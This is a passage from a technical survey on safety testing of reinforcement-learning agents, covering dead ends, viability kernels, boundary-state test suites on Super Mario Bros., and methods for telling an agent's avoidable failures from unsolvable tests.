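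Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, looked for dead ends in the records of patients with sepsis in intensive care. They gave a reward of −1 for a transition to death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The optimal value of an action is then minus the lowest probability of death achievable after taking it. In a dead end, every action has a value of exactly −1. In cell 1 of the strip with unreliable jumps, a step has a value of −1 and a jump −0.19, so the values also show how dangerous each action is, which the search's labels do not.

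A neural network needs many recorded outcomes to learn these values. Its estimates are approximate, so the user also has to choose a threshold, which Fatemi and colleagues set at −0.7 instead of −1 in a small test game. The search needs a simulator, but no records or threshold. The boundary states are the ones next to dead ends, and Fatemi and colleagues add that these may be the most important states to warn about, because they may offer the last chance to prevent failure.

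*Inevitable collision states*, a 2004 robotics paper, defines these states as those from which a robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever path it follows. LaValle's planning textbook, in the section *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. If the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², it needs about 48 metres to stop, so unless it can steer around the wall, the collision became unavoidable long before that point. At 50 km/h it needs only about 12 metres. The boundary states are those in which the vehicle can just stop in time if it brakes immediately.

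To calculate such states, an engineer has to know how the robot moves and where the obstacles are or will be. The search starts without this information and works by trying actions and observing what happens. Even with the information, the calculation is hard. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations are either too cautious or don't properly guarantee safety.

The viability kernel, a concept from control theory, is the set of states from which a system can avoid failure forever. In a deterministic task, it contains exactly the states that are not bad. Heim and colleagues illustrate it with a spaceship that hovers at one of several heights and can fall or fire its thrusters at one of two levels. States 1, 2 and 3 are in the kernel. In state 4 the ship has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing, and state 5 is the crash. State 3 is a boundary state because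 only one of the three actions keeps the ship in the kernel.

Heim and colleagues also count how many actions in each state keep the system in the kernel. This count distinguishes a boundary state with only one safe action from one with only one fatal action, a difference that the search does not record. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) defines the "viable set" as all state-action pairs that lead into the kernel. In a deterministic task, a boundary state is then a state in the kernel with at least one action outside the viable set.

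The standard way to calculate a kernel resembles the backward reasoning on the strip. It starts with all the states that are not failures, K₀, and in each round removes those in which no action is certain to stay within the remaining set:

Kₖ₊₁ = Kₖ ∩ {s : some action a leads from s into Kₖ with probability 1}.

After k rounds, the set contains the states from which a policy can stay safe for at least k more steps. On the strip with reliable jumps, the first round removes the tops of the pits, and later rounds remove nothing.

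In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) proved under fairly general conditions that these sets converge to the viability kernel, and trained neural networks to estimate them from recorded data. Their kernel contains the states where the lowest achievable probability of failure is 0, while bad states are those where it is 1. With unreliable jumps, this probability is 0.19 in cell 1, so the cell belongs to neither set.

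Wang and Zhang warn that wrongly removing a state can't be undone and may lead to more states being removed in later rounds. The depth-first search has the same weakness when it abandons a state after a few unlucky tries. Calculating a kernel requires a model of the task or a large set of recorded transitions, but it covers a whole region of states. The search needs only a simulator, but it labels only states along a single trace.

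### Critical states

A "critical state" is usually one in which the choice of action matters a great deal, according to the agent's own estimates. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average value of all the actions by more than a threshold t:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t.

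They wanted to show what a robot had learned so that people could decide whether to use it and when to take control. The robot's errors are informative for these decisions. For example, a prospective passenger should know if a self-driving car does not treat a red light as critical.

The same property is a serious drawback for finding dangerous test states. Suppose an agent has learned nothing about pits and, in cell 1, values a step at 4.5 and a jump at 4.6. The best value exceeds the average by only 0.05, so the state will probably not count as critical, even though a step is fatal. The search would still find the pit because it does not use the agent. The tester also needs access to the agent's values to calculate the gap.

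Even when the action values are correct, measures of this kind can miss a rare fatal action. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) describes a car on a straight, empty road. A sharp turn would send it into a wall, but most other actions make little difference, so the variance of the action values may be low. If one of n actions is worth 100 points less than the others, which are all equal, the variance is 10,000 × (1/n)(1 − 1/n), or 2,500 with two actions and 475 with twenty.

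The formal definition of a boundary state is too broad. A state qualifies if a single action can make a crash unavoidable, so a car driving beside a wall may be in a boundary state the whole way along it. A tester would then have far too many states to choose from, most of them easy for any competent driver.

Some measures label states as critical even where there is no danger. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) ranks states by how much choosing an action reduces the variance of the return. Its experiments use a threshold chosen so that 10% of states count as critical, however safe the task is.

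More recent work applies the idea to language models that act over many steps. *CARL* (2025) reports that action entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available actions, is higher in states where the choice matters more. In these states, several actions look plausible and the best one is hard to identify. Huang and colleagues, in an alternative version of their definition, look for low entropy instead. They trained their agents to act as randomly as they could without losing much reward, so those agents were decisive only where they had learned that the choice mattered. Whether high or low entropy marks an important state can therefore depend on the agent.

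*Critical-State RL* (2026), which deals with language models that use tools, counts a state as critical only if, among other conditions, the actions the agent might currently choose there differ in value. Cell 1 would therefore not be critical for an agent that always steps into the pit from there. This condition makes sense for choosing where to train, because an agent that always takes the same action gets no chance to compare actions. A safety test, however, has to include cell 1, because the agent would fail there every time.

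## Safety tests that start near boundary states

To test an agent for safety, a tester plays the first part of the reference trace, stops at or near a boundary state and lets the agent's own policy take over. The rest of the trace shows one way to survive from there, so if the agent dies soon after taking over, it has probably made an avoidable mistake.

### Running a test case

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, a test case is an action trace, and the tester also chooses a test length l. The tester replays the trace from the start of the task, and then the agent's policy picks the next l actions. The test fails if the agent enters an unsafe state during those l actions and passes otherwise. A test case is invalid if the replay consistently ends the episode before the agent can take over, for example because Mario dies.

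A pass means only that the agent survived. An agent that ran against a pipe for all l steps would pass, because the safety tests do not require progress.

The test length l should be much longer than the shortest path to the next unsafe state. On the strip of cells with pits at 2 and 5, a tester can replay one step to put the character on cell 1. If the agent then steps again, the character is at the top of the first pit after one action and at the bottom after two. With l = 1, the test would end during the fall, so the agent would pass.

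If l is too large, the tester may attribute a failure to the wrong state. Suppose the agent correctly jumps from cell 1 to cell 3, steps to cell 4 and then steps into the second pit. It reaches the bottom with its fourth action. The agent passes the test for cell 1 with l = 2 but fails it with l = 4, although it made its mistake at cell 4.

The tester runs each test case several times because the game involves chance and the policy may have to break ties between equally good actions. A few repetitions may provide only limited evidence, but they help to distinguish a test that the agent always fails from one that it fails occasionally.

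When a test case is repeated, some runs can end during the replay, before the agent takes over, and the three verdicts do not cover these runs. If steps on the strip slip one time in ten, a replay of step, jump, step, meant to reach cell 4, lands the character in the first pit in 10% of runs. These deaths are too rare to make the test case invalid, but if the tester counts them as failures, even a perfect agent fails 10% of the time. It would be better to discard any run that ends during the replay.

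### The simple and interval suites

The simple test suite, ST, contains one test case for each boundary state that the search labelled. If DB is the list of their depths, meaning the number of actions in the reference trace before each one, then

ST = {the first d actions of the reference trace : d ∈ DB}.

Testers of ordinary programs also try values slightly to either side of a boundary. The interval suite IT(is) does the same by stopping the replay up to *is* actions earlier or later:

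IT(is) = {the first d + off actions of the reference trace : d ∈ DB, −is ≤ off ≤ is}.

A negative offset gives the agent a few more actions before the dangerous point. With a positive offset, the agent takes over after the critical move in the reference trace. At a pit, for example, Mario might already be in the air.

The interval suite can also make up for labels that the search missed. On the strip, a search that tries steps first labels cells 1 and 4 but not cells 0 and 3, where a jump is fatal. With l = 2, an agent that always jumps passes both tests in the simple suite. IT(1) starts the agent from all four cells, and the same agent fails at cells 0 and 3. (IT(1) also contains the complete reference trace, which ends at the goal, so that test case is invalid.)

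All these test cases stay on the reference trace. In ordinary boundary testing, a tester would also try values beyond the boundary, but here that would mean starting the agent in a bad state. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* calls this a "losing position" and rules it out because the agent cannot avoid a safety violation from there, so the test would not show what the agent has learned.

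### Action coverage and losing positions

The action coverage suite AC(k) borrows from combinatorial testing. For each boundary state, the tester goes back k actions along the reference trace and from there plays every possible combination of k actions:

AC(k) = {the first d − k actions of the reference trace, followed by c : d ∈ DB, c ∈ Aᵏ},

where Aᵏ is the set of all sequences of k actions. The agent takes over after the last of them. The aim is to find out which combinations of actions near a boundary state lead to unsafe behaviour.

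The suites differ greatly in size. Suppose a reference trace has boundary states at depths 20, 50 and 51. IT(2) replays 18 to 22 actions for the first, 48 to 52 for the second and 49 to 53 for the third. That makes 15 test cases, but four are duplicates, so 11 are distinct. AC(2) has |A|² test cases for each boundary state, which is 4 with two actions and 25 with five.

| Suite | Test cases with two actions | Test cases with five actions |
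|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 3 |
| IT(2) | 11 | 11 |
| AC(2) | 12 | 75 |

With ten repetitions, AC(2) with five actions takes 750 runs for just these three boundary states, and AC(3) would take 3,750.

A more serious problem is that AC(k) breaks the rule about losing positions. The interval suite follows a trace that succeeded, but AC(k) plays arbitrary actions, and some of them may already have doomed the agent when it takes over. The boundary state at cell 4 of the strip shows how this happens. For AC(2), the tester goes back two actions, to cell 1, and tries four combinations:

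| Actions played from cell 1 | Where the replay ends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| step, step | bottom of the first pit | invalid |
| step, jump | bottom of the first pit | invalid |
| jump, step | cell 4 | depends on the agent |
| jump, jump | top of the second pit | every agent fails |

The "invalid" verdict removes the first two cases because the episode is already over, but not the last, because the character is still falling and the episode has not ended. A perfect agent would therefore fail one of the two remaining tests.

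This is hard to avoid in the example with boundary states at depths 50 and 51. For the state at depth 51, the tester replays 49 actions and then tries every pair of actions. One pair starts with the action from the reference trace, which in a deterministic game leads to the boundary state at depth 50, and continues with an action that is fatal there. Unless death is immediate, the agent takes over in a losing position.

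A high failure rate on AC(k) may therefore be due more to the test cases than to the agent. The rates are also hard to compare between agents with different actions. If the tester builds the suite from each agent's own action set, an agent with more actions is tested on different combinations, and a different share of them may be impossible to pass.

The idea behind AC(k) is still sound. One unusual action before a jump can leave Mario slower or further back than in the reference trace, and an agent that has learned to jump only at full speed may fail from there. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* had already suggested a similar test, in which an agent plays normally, is made to take k random actions and then regains control. The paper warns testers to make sure that the episode does not end during the k actions. For safety tests, they also have to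 make sure that the agent can still survive afterwards, for instance by searching for a sequence of actions that passes the test. Betten and colleagues likewise say of policy testing in general that a test case no action sequence can pass gives no information about the quality of the policy.

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, avoid losing positions by choosing test states in a different way. (Tappler and Könighofer worked on this method too.) They rank each state by how much the agent's choice of action matters there:

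rank(s) = the maximum, over all pairs of actions a and a′, of e(s, a) − e(s, a′),

where e(s, a) is the highest probability of staying safe that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s. On the strip with reliable jumps, a jump from cell 1 leaves this probability at 1 and a step reduces it to 0, so cell 1 has the highest possible rank of 1. At the top of a pit, both actions have a value of 0, so the rank is 0 and there is no reason to test the agent there. If jumps fall one cell short with probability 0.1, the rank of cell 1 drops to 0.81, the chance of surviving both pits.

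Before testing any of the agent's decisions, Pranger and colleagues also set aside every state from which even the safest policy would miss the required safety level. They then test the agent's choices in the highest-ranked states, hold those choices fixed in the model and recalculate the ranking. This method requires a complete model of the task with its transition probabilities. AC(k) needs only a simulator, so it is easier to apply to a game like Mario, but the tester has to find the losing positions separately.

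### The Mario experiments of 2022

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* applies the three suites to agents trained on the first level of Super Mario Bros., level 1-1. The agents were double deep Q-networks, which use one network to choose actions and an older copy of it to estimate how good the chosen actions are. The researchers took the program from a public tutorial and trained agents with three action sets:

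- The 2-moves agent could run fast to the right or jump to the right.
- The basic agent could also run slowly to the right or left.
- The right-complex agent could not run left, but it could run slowly to the right and press up or down. It had the largest action set.

The main results come from agents trained for 80,000 episodes, twice as many as the tutorial suggests. The researchers stopped there because they saw little improvement after 40,000. Training took several days on a computing cluster, whereas the search for the reference trace took a few minutes on a laptop. In the safety tests, each agent played for l = 40 steps after taking over, and each test case ran 10 times.

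Every suite found safety violations in every agent. In the simple suite, the right-complex agent died in about 38% of test runs. The 2-moves agent was the safest, but it still died in 10% of runs after far more training than the tutorial recommends.

The right-complex agent had the fewest problems at the early boundary states, which agents explore most because every training episode starts at the beginning of the level. An agent reaches the later obstacles only if it survives the first ones.

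The interval suite found violations that the simple suite missed, for example around the third and fourth boundary states. There, the agent survived when it took over exactly at the boundary state but sometimes died when it took over slightly earlier or later. The simple suite alone would have made both places look safe, which is good evidence for testing more than one point near each boundary.

The difference between 38% and 10% is weaker evidence that a larger action set makes an agent less safe. The agents differed only in their action set, number of training episodes and reward scheme, so each percentage seems to come from a single trained network. Another training run with the same settings might have given a different result. The reference trace may also have favoured the 2-moves agent, because the search used the same two moves as that agent. An agent that often runs slowly may have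 had less practice with the fast approaches that the tests start from.

The test length also makes it harder to tell which boundary state caused a failure. The level takes roughly 300 actions and has at least 12 boundary states, so they are at most about 25 actions apart on average. Many of the 40-step tests probably ran past the next boundary state. A single pit that the agent could not cross may have caused failures in two or more test cases, in which case the overall failure rate counts the same weakness more than once.

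### Sparse rewards and a harder level

Under the normal reward scheme, the points for progress over a whole level far outweigh the 25 lost for dying. The researchers therefore also trained agents with sparse rewards: 10 points for completing each of five segments of the level, 1 for defeating an enemy and 10 for picking up a power-up. Dying still lost the agent 25 points, now half of what it could earn by completing all five segments. They expected this to encourage safer play.

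Training with sparse rewards mostly made the agents less safe. After 20,000 training episodes, the agents with sparse rewards did worse than those with normal rewards in every comparison except one, the right-complex agent on the simple suite. The right-complex agent with sparse rewards behaved safely at boundary state 12, where its counterpart with normal rewards had failed despite longer training, but it was worse at most other states, especially early in the level. The researchers suggest that training with sparse rewards may have worked less well. This seems plausible, since an agent that rarely receives a reward gets little information about which actions help, and so may not learn to avoid dying even when the relative penalty for it is heavier.

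The same agent gave the inconsistent result described earlier, in which the simple suite exposed a failure at boundary state 11 that the larger interval suite missed.

The researchers trained another set of agents for 80,000 episodes on level 1-2, which has more boundary states. These agents did considerably worse than those trained on level 1-1. The 2-moves agent was again the safest, but it failed almost every time at several boundary states. An average over the whole suite would not show this pattern, because an agent that fails half of its runs at every boundary state has the same average as one that always fails at half of the states and never at the others. The second agent has a few specific weaknesses that a developer can look for.

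A failure rate close to 100% can also mean that the test is impossible to pass. An agent can pass tests in the simple and interval suites by following the rest of the reference trace, provided the game responds as it did during the search. AC(k) tests are not guaranteed to be passable. Action coverage testing was also slow on this level, and the AC(2) suite for the right-complex agent did not finish before the paper's submission deadline.

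### Random actions and shorter tests

In their 2024 experiments, Tappler and colleagues made two changes to the tests. First, they gave each action the agent chose a 1% chance of being replaced by a random one. They reasoned that random actions take the agent to more states, so the same test case covers more of the task, and also show how close the agent comes to danger. In a gridworld with lava, for example, an agent that walks along the edge of the lava may survive every ordinary test, but a single random move can kill it. An agent that keeps one square away is much less likely to die from such a move.

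If each step has a 1% chance of a random action, the chance of at least one in a 40-step test is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With only two actions to choose from, half of the random actions will match the agent's own choice, so the agent's behaviour changes in only about 18% of runs. A tester therefore needs many repetitions to see the effect of random actions.

Random actions also cause even a perfect agent to fail sometimes. If one of two actions is fatal at a boundary state, a test that starts there has a 0.5% chance that a random first action makes failure unavoidable, regardless of the agent's policy. This is tolerable when the tester compares two agents on the same tests, because both face the same risk. But a single failure no longer proves that the agent made a mistake, so the tester has to check whether the fatal action was chosen by the policy or at random.

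The second change was to end each test before the agent reaches the next boundary state, so that each result concerns only one dangerous place and one pit no longer causes several failures. However, this can conflict with the earlier advice to make l considerably larger than the shortest path to an unsafe state. If boundary states are at depths 50 and 51, a test that starts at the first and ends before the second cannot include any actions. The tester could treat adjacent boundary states as one dangerous stretch and end the test after the last of them.

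### States that the agent might never reach

These tests may start the agent in states that it would never enter by itself. A cautious agent may jump well before the edge of a pit, so a test that starts at the very edge measures a skill that it does not need. The right-complex agent's failure rate of 38% is the probability that it fails after the tester has put it at a boundary state, not the share of its normal games in which it died. If an agent entered a particular boundary state in only one game in 1,000 and then failed 38% of the time, that state would cause about one death in 2,600 games.

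*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) avoids part of this problem. Its test cases set only the initial configuration of the environment, such as the starting position and speed of a car. They change nothing after the agent's first action, "to ensure the authenticity of the scenario", so any dangerous state later in the run is one the agent got itself into.

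The two designs are more similar than they seem. In both, the tester decides where the agent starts, and nobody interferes after the agent takes over. Replay has an advantage because it can only produce states that the permitted actions can reach from the normal start of the task, whereas a tester who sets positions and speeds directly can create a situation that could never occur. However, replay cannot guarantee that the agent being tested would ever choose those actions.

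Such states are still worth testing. Lan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that has to continue safely after taking over from a human driver, who may have been driving faster or closer to the kerb than the system ever would. In other tasks, a gust of wind, a slipping wheel or an action that fails to execute could put the agent in a state that its own policy would have avoided. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* takes the strict view that a safe agent should not violate safety in any situation it faces. This standard is reasonable as long as it excludes losing positions.

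Lan and colleagues tested agents only from states they call controllable, meaning states that lie on a run with a high return and are at least L steps from its end. They excluded other states because there may be no successful policy from a random state. The states on a reference trace are controllable in much the same sense, although the trace only has to finish the task and may earn little reward.

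Their results suggest that an agent's normal performance is a poor guide to how it copes with these states. Like their PPO agents on a humanoid body, agents trained with SAC, another common algorithm, collapsed, failing in 0.92% of ordinary runs but from 38% of the states they took over from other SAC agents. Training agents to withstand small errors in their observations did not reliably help. On a two-legged walker, agents trained this way failed from 75–89% of the states they took over, about as often as ordinary PPO agents.

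Different training reduces these failures. Lan and colleagues started some training episodes from states in the agent's own earlier runs, which cut the failure rates of SAC agents to less than a third in most settings without hurting their ordinary performance. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward as the standard agent when it took over from human players in the video game Amidar. A failed test near a boundary state can therefore point to a problem that a developer can fix.

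To find out which test states the agent is likely to enter, a tester can record its ordinary games and check how often they pass close to each state. Failures in states that the agent often visits are the most urgent. The agent's value estimates may also help identify unfamiliar states. On the humanoid body, SAC agents gave an average value of about 590 to states from their own runs. For states that they took over from other SAC agents, the average was 305 where they succeeded and 103 where they failed. A low estimate may therefore indicate that a state is unfamiliar, but the values for successes and failures overlapped too much to predict individual results. Unlike the tests themselves, this check also requires access to the network's values.

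The tests can also leave out dangerous states that the agent does enter, arguably a more serious problem. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that a single reference trace may not lead to every safety-critical situation. If a level has an upper and a lower route and the trace takes the lower one, no test starts on the upper one. The tests may also miss failures far from any boundary state, because an agent can succeed at a difficult task and fail at an easier one, as earlier work cited by Lin and colleagues shows. In 2024, Tappler and colleagues found such a gap on Mario level 1-3. They retrained agents to correct the faults that the tests had found. The retrained agents passed almost every test but still earned little reward, because they failed at a point that the suite did not cover.

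## Telling an agent's fault from an unsolvable test

A failed test counts against an agent only if some other behaviour would have passed. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, then used a search to re-examine the test states from which it crashed. At least half of the crashes were unavoidable, so a tester who blamed the agent for every crash would have reported at least twice as many faults as there were.

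*Debugging a Policy* (2022) calls the task of deciding whether a failure was avoidable the "bug confirmation problem". A test case is solvable if some sequence of actions can pass it. Finding one such sequence proves this, but proving that a test case is unsolvable requires ruling out every sequence. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) points out that deciding whether an agent did as well as possible from a given state is as hard as finding the best plan from there. Practical methods therefore look for evidence that a test was solvable and ignore the failure if they find none.

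### Three standards of fault

For safety, Eniser and colleagues compare two probabilities. P(π, s) is the probability that an agent with policy π violates safety after starting from state s, and P\*(s) is the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. The agent is at fault if

P(π, s) > P\*(s).

On the strip with unreliable jumps, even the best policy dies from cell 1 with probability 0.19, so a 19% death rate from there doesn't indicate a fault in the agent. An agent that steps from cell 1 is at fault because it dies every time.

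P\*(s) is usually unknown, so a simpler standard is to count a failure as the agent's fault if another policy passes the same test. This takes only one run of each policy, but it can lead testers to mistake bad luck for a fault. Suppose an agent has to choose between a bridge that holds 99% of the time and one that holds half the time. If it takes the better bridge and falls, another policy might still get across on the worse one. Eniser and colleagues call a failure a "seed-bug" if another policy would have succeeded with the same random draws, and they use seed-bugs as a practical substitute for faults by the stricter standard. In the spacecraft task, about 98% of the seed-bugs they found were also faults by that stricter standard.

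Under a broader standard, the agent is at fault whenever its expected reward is lower than it could have been. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adopts this standard, which faults an agent that runs against a pipe for a whole test even though the agent would pass a safety test. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) makes a similar distinction for planning tasks. An agent has a "qualitative" bug if it fails to reach a goal it could have reached, and a "quantitative" bug if it reaches the goal at an unnecessarily high cost.

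The safety and reward standards can conflict. Suppose a safe route earns 20 points, while a risky one earns 30 points with probability 0.9 and loses 25 with probability 0.1. The risky route averages 24.5 points, so taking the safe route is a fault by the reward standard, while taking the risky route is a fault by the safety standard. The tester has to decide which standard applies before counting faults.

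### What the reference trace proves

In a deterministic game, if a test starts from a state on the reference trace, the rest of the trace shows that the test is solvable. An agent that has the same moves available and still dies has therefore made a mistake. Because no other agent has to pass the test to show that it is solvable, this method can find mistakes that every trained agent makes. But the trace doesn't show whether states outside it are solvable, such as the losing positions that action coverage suites can create.

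In a random environment, the trace shows that escape is possible but not that it is likely, because the search may have found the trace by luck. A tester can estimate how often the trace works by saving the state in which the agent takes over and replaying the rest of the trace from there many times. The best policy does at least as well as any fixed sequence of actions, so the failure rate of the replays is an upper limit on the best policy's failure probability, P\*(s), apart from sampling error. If 20% of the replays fail and the agent fails in 50% of its runs from the same state, the agent's decisions account for at least 30 percentage points of its failure rate.

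This limit can be too high. In the earlier example of slipping steps, the replay died in 19% of runs, although a policy that adjusted to each slip never died. An agent that died in 15% of runs would therefore appear to have no fault. The check can miss faults, but with enough runs it will rarely report false ones.

A trace can also depend on information that the agent doesn't have. The search works by trial and error, so its solution may avoid an enemy that is still off-screen. An agent that sees only the last four frames may be unable to tell which move is safe.

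### Running other policies on the same test

When there is no known solution, the tester can check whether another policy passes. Kang and colleagues used this approach because they could not check by hand whether every test case was solvable. Each test case for their simulated self-driving car consists of 66 numbers that set conditions such as the route, the weather and the other vehicles. Whether the car can complete the drive depends on many unwritten constraints. For each of their three tasks, they chose an independently trained validation policy and counted a failure only if that policy passed the same test case.

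| Task | Failure rate of the agent under test | Failure rate of the validation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Car climbing out of a valley | 1.1% | 0% |
| Two-legged walker | 1.6% | 0% |
| Self-driving car | 7.2% | 2.5% |

These rates come from random test cases. In the worst case, where the self-driving agent fails every case that its validation policy fails, the check discards 2.5/7.2, or about 35%, of the agent's failures. Some of those cases may be impossible, but in others both policies may have made a mistake. The discarded share could be higher for cases found by a fuzzer, which looks for difficult situations, so even the two rates of 0% are only mildly reassuring.

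The check can also count bad luck as a fault. Suppose a test is so random that any good policy passes it half the time. If the agent and the validation policy are equally good and the tester runs each once, there is a 25% chance that the agent fails and the validation policy passes. Running both repeatedly would show that they do equally well.

Betten and colleagues use several policies instead of one. They score each test case's difficulty as the share of policies that fail it, but a case that all of them fail scores 0 because no policy has shown that it is solvable. With five policies, a case that three of them fail scores 3/5 = 0.6, and the highest possible score is 0.8, for a case that only one policy passes.

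A very hard case can therefore score the same as one that every policy passes. If each policy independently has a 90% chance of failing a solvable case, all five will fail it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With 15 policies, the probability that all of them fail falls to about 0.21. But policies trained the same way often share weaknesses, in which case adding more of them helps less.

For their experiments, Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 policies with PPO for each of four simplified Atari games. They used 15 of them to select test cases and 20 others, about equally strong, to measure how hard the selected cases were. A policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. The candidate cases came from a genetic algorithm that favoured high difficulty scores and from MDPFuzz, a fuzzer that tried to make a single policy fail. As a baseline, Betten and colleagues selected cases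 that one policy failed and at least one other passed. The 20 policies failed more often on the cases selected with the difficulty score:

| Game | Increase, genetic algorithm (percentage points) | Increase, MDPFuzz (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 23 | 5 |
| Breakout | 15 | 17 |
| Seaquest | 14 | 10 |
| Space Invaders | 6 | 6 |

The share of candidate cases that at least one policy passed ranged from about 90% to about 40%, with the lowest figures in Space Invaders. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the cases no policy passed were unsolvable, because their policies were strong. This is plausible, but the policies all came from the same training program and could all fail the same solvable cases. For tests this short, exhaustive search could sometimes show whether a case is solvable. Their version of Breakout has three actions and no randomness, so a computer could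 try all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten actions.

Each added policy makes the selected tests harder, but by less each time, while the computation needed to run the policies grows in proportion to their number. Choosing only the highest-scoring cases also produces a rather uniform suite. When Betten and colleagues did this in Asterix, one of the 20 policies accounted for 91% of all passes. Their full method therefore groups cases by how differently the policies play them and how confident the policies are at the start, and keeps only the hardest case in each group. This spread the passes in Asterix almost evenly among the policies.

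Combining moves from policies that all fail a test can show that the test was solvable. Suppose that on the strip with reliable jumps, an agent gets from cell 0 to cell 4 and then steps into the second pit. A policy that always jumps lands in the first pit when it starts from cell 0, but from cell 4 it jumps to the goal. The agent's first three moves followed by the other policy's jump solve the task, so the agent's failure was avoidable. With only these two policies, the difficulty score for a test from cell 0 would be 0.

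Sievers and colleagues combine policies in this way. They use versions of the agent saved during training, so they don't have to train more. They tested the method on planning problems without randomness. In a block-stacking domain, it proved that 35.4% of the agent's failures were avoidable. The best earlier method proved this for 48.1%, and the two together did so for 75%. The combination confirmed that 99.3% of failures were avoidable in a transport domain, but only 3.2% in a domain called Childsnack. A low figure is hard to interpret, because the remaining failures could be unavoidable or just hard to prove avoidable.

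### Making the test easier

Metamorphic testing can reveal an agent's fault without a second policy. Software testers use it when they do not know a program's correct output but know how its outputs for two inputs should be related. For example, a route planner's shortest route between two towns should not get longer when someone adds a road to the map. The π-fuzz framework, by Eniser and colleagues, applies the idea to agents. It makes a situation easier, and if the agent then does worse, the agent must have made an avoidable mistake.

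One of their agents drives along a two-lane highway and has to avoid other cars. Suppose it crashes in 4% of runs from a certain state. The tester removes one car ahead of it, and the agent now crashes in 15% of runs. A driver could have made the same decisions as if the missing car were still there, and would then have crashed at most 4% of the time. At least 11 percentage points of the new crash rate were therefore avoidable. If s is the original state and t the easier one, the argument is

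P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t).

The first step holds only if t is at least as easy as s. Eniser and colleagues require that for every policy in s, some policy in t succeeds whenever the first one does. Removing a car meets this requirement in their simulation because the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes. On a real road, the car might have been holding back a reckless driver, so removing it could make the road more dangerous.

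The requirement is less certain to hold in another of their tasks, where they smooth the ground under a two-legged robot. Smooth ground is usually easier to walk on, but the smoothing might remove a bump that the robot had pushed off from. When the tester compares single runs with the same random draws, the remaining cars or other moving objects must behave the same way in both runs. If the simulator draws a random number for each car in turn, removing one car could change what all the others do.

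The changes that make a situation easier should be small. If the easier situation is too easy, even a poor agent will pass, and if the original is too hard, the agent will fail both. Eniser and colleagues therefore make only one change at a time.

On the highway, they could calculate the true answers. Their rule reported 553.2 faults and 71.2 seed-bugs on average, compared with 588.7 and 79.8 by exact calculation. A simpler rule, which expects the agent to choose the same next action in the easier situation, found only 40.3 real seed-bugs. It can also report faults where there are none, since there may be more than one good way to drive.

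These are strong results, but the rule for faults can flag a perfect agent by chance. The framework estimates each crash probability from 50 runs and may compare a test state with up to 500 harder versions. If even a perfect agent would crash in 10% of runs from the test state and from every harder version, it will probably crash about five times in 50 runs from the test state. The chance of no crashes in 50 runs of any one harder version is only about 0.5%, but the chance that this happens for at least one of 500 versions is about 92%. The agent would then appear to do better in a harder situation, and the framework would report a fault. Repeating the suspicious comparison with new runs would remove most of these errors.

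The rule also never detects an agent that crashes equally often with and without the extra car. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a testing tool that includes metamorphic tests, states that metamorphic relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) adds that π-fuzz needs people to supply the ways of making a state easier and checks only conditions that apply at every moment, such as not having crashed. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* removes some of the manual work by deriving relations between states automatically, but only for classical planning problems.

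The 2025 version of the framework applies the same idea to reward. It runs the agent N times from each of the two states and reports a fault if every run from the easier state earns less than the corresponding run from the harder one. If the agent does equally well in both and ties are impossible, ten pairs of runs produce a false alarm with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. However, a change that makes a state safer can reduce the reward available. In the sparse reward scheme for Mario, defeating an enemy earned a point, so even a perfect agent might earn less if that enemy were removed.

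### The same failure under different rules

The table shows how each rule would classify four failures on the strip. Jumps are reliable in the first three but sometimes fall short in the last.

| What the agent does | At fault? | Reference trace | One validation policy | Several policies with the same random draws | Metamorphic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from cell 1; other policies jump | yes | counted | counted | counted | counted only if the agent survives a harder version |
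| Steps from cell 1; so do all other policies | yes | counted | ignored | ignored | counted only if the agent survives a harder version |
| Takes over at the top of a pit | no | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Jumps from cell 1, but the jump falls short | no | counted | counted if the other policy is luckier | ignored | ignored if the random draws are the same |

The reference trace is the only one of these methods that reliably catches a mistake shared by every policy, so it is the best evidence for states on the trace, as long as the tester also replays the rest of the trace to check that its success wasn't luck. For other states, several policies trained by different methods are probably the most practical choice. The metamorphic rule is a useful addition if the agent is already fairly good and there is an obvious way to make the task easier.

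A tester could instead try to generate only solvable cases. MDPFuzz uses hand-set limits on its changes to the starting state to exclude cases where a crash is unavoidable. Enişer (2025) objects in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* that such limits can be difficult or impossible to set for complex tasks and may prevent the fuzzer from exploring enough. Staying within the limits also doesn't prove that a particular case is solvable.

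### Using the same tests for other agents

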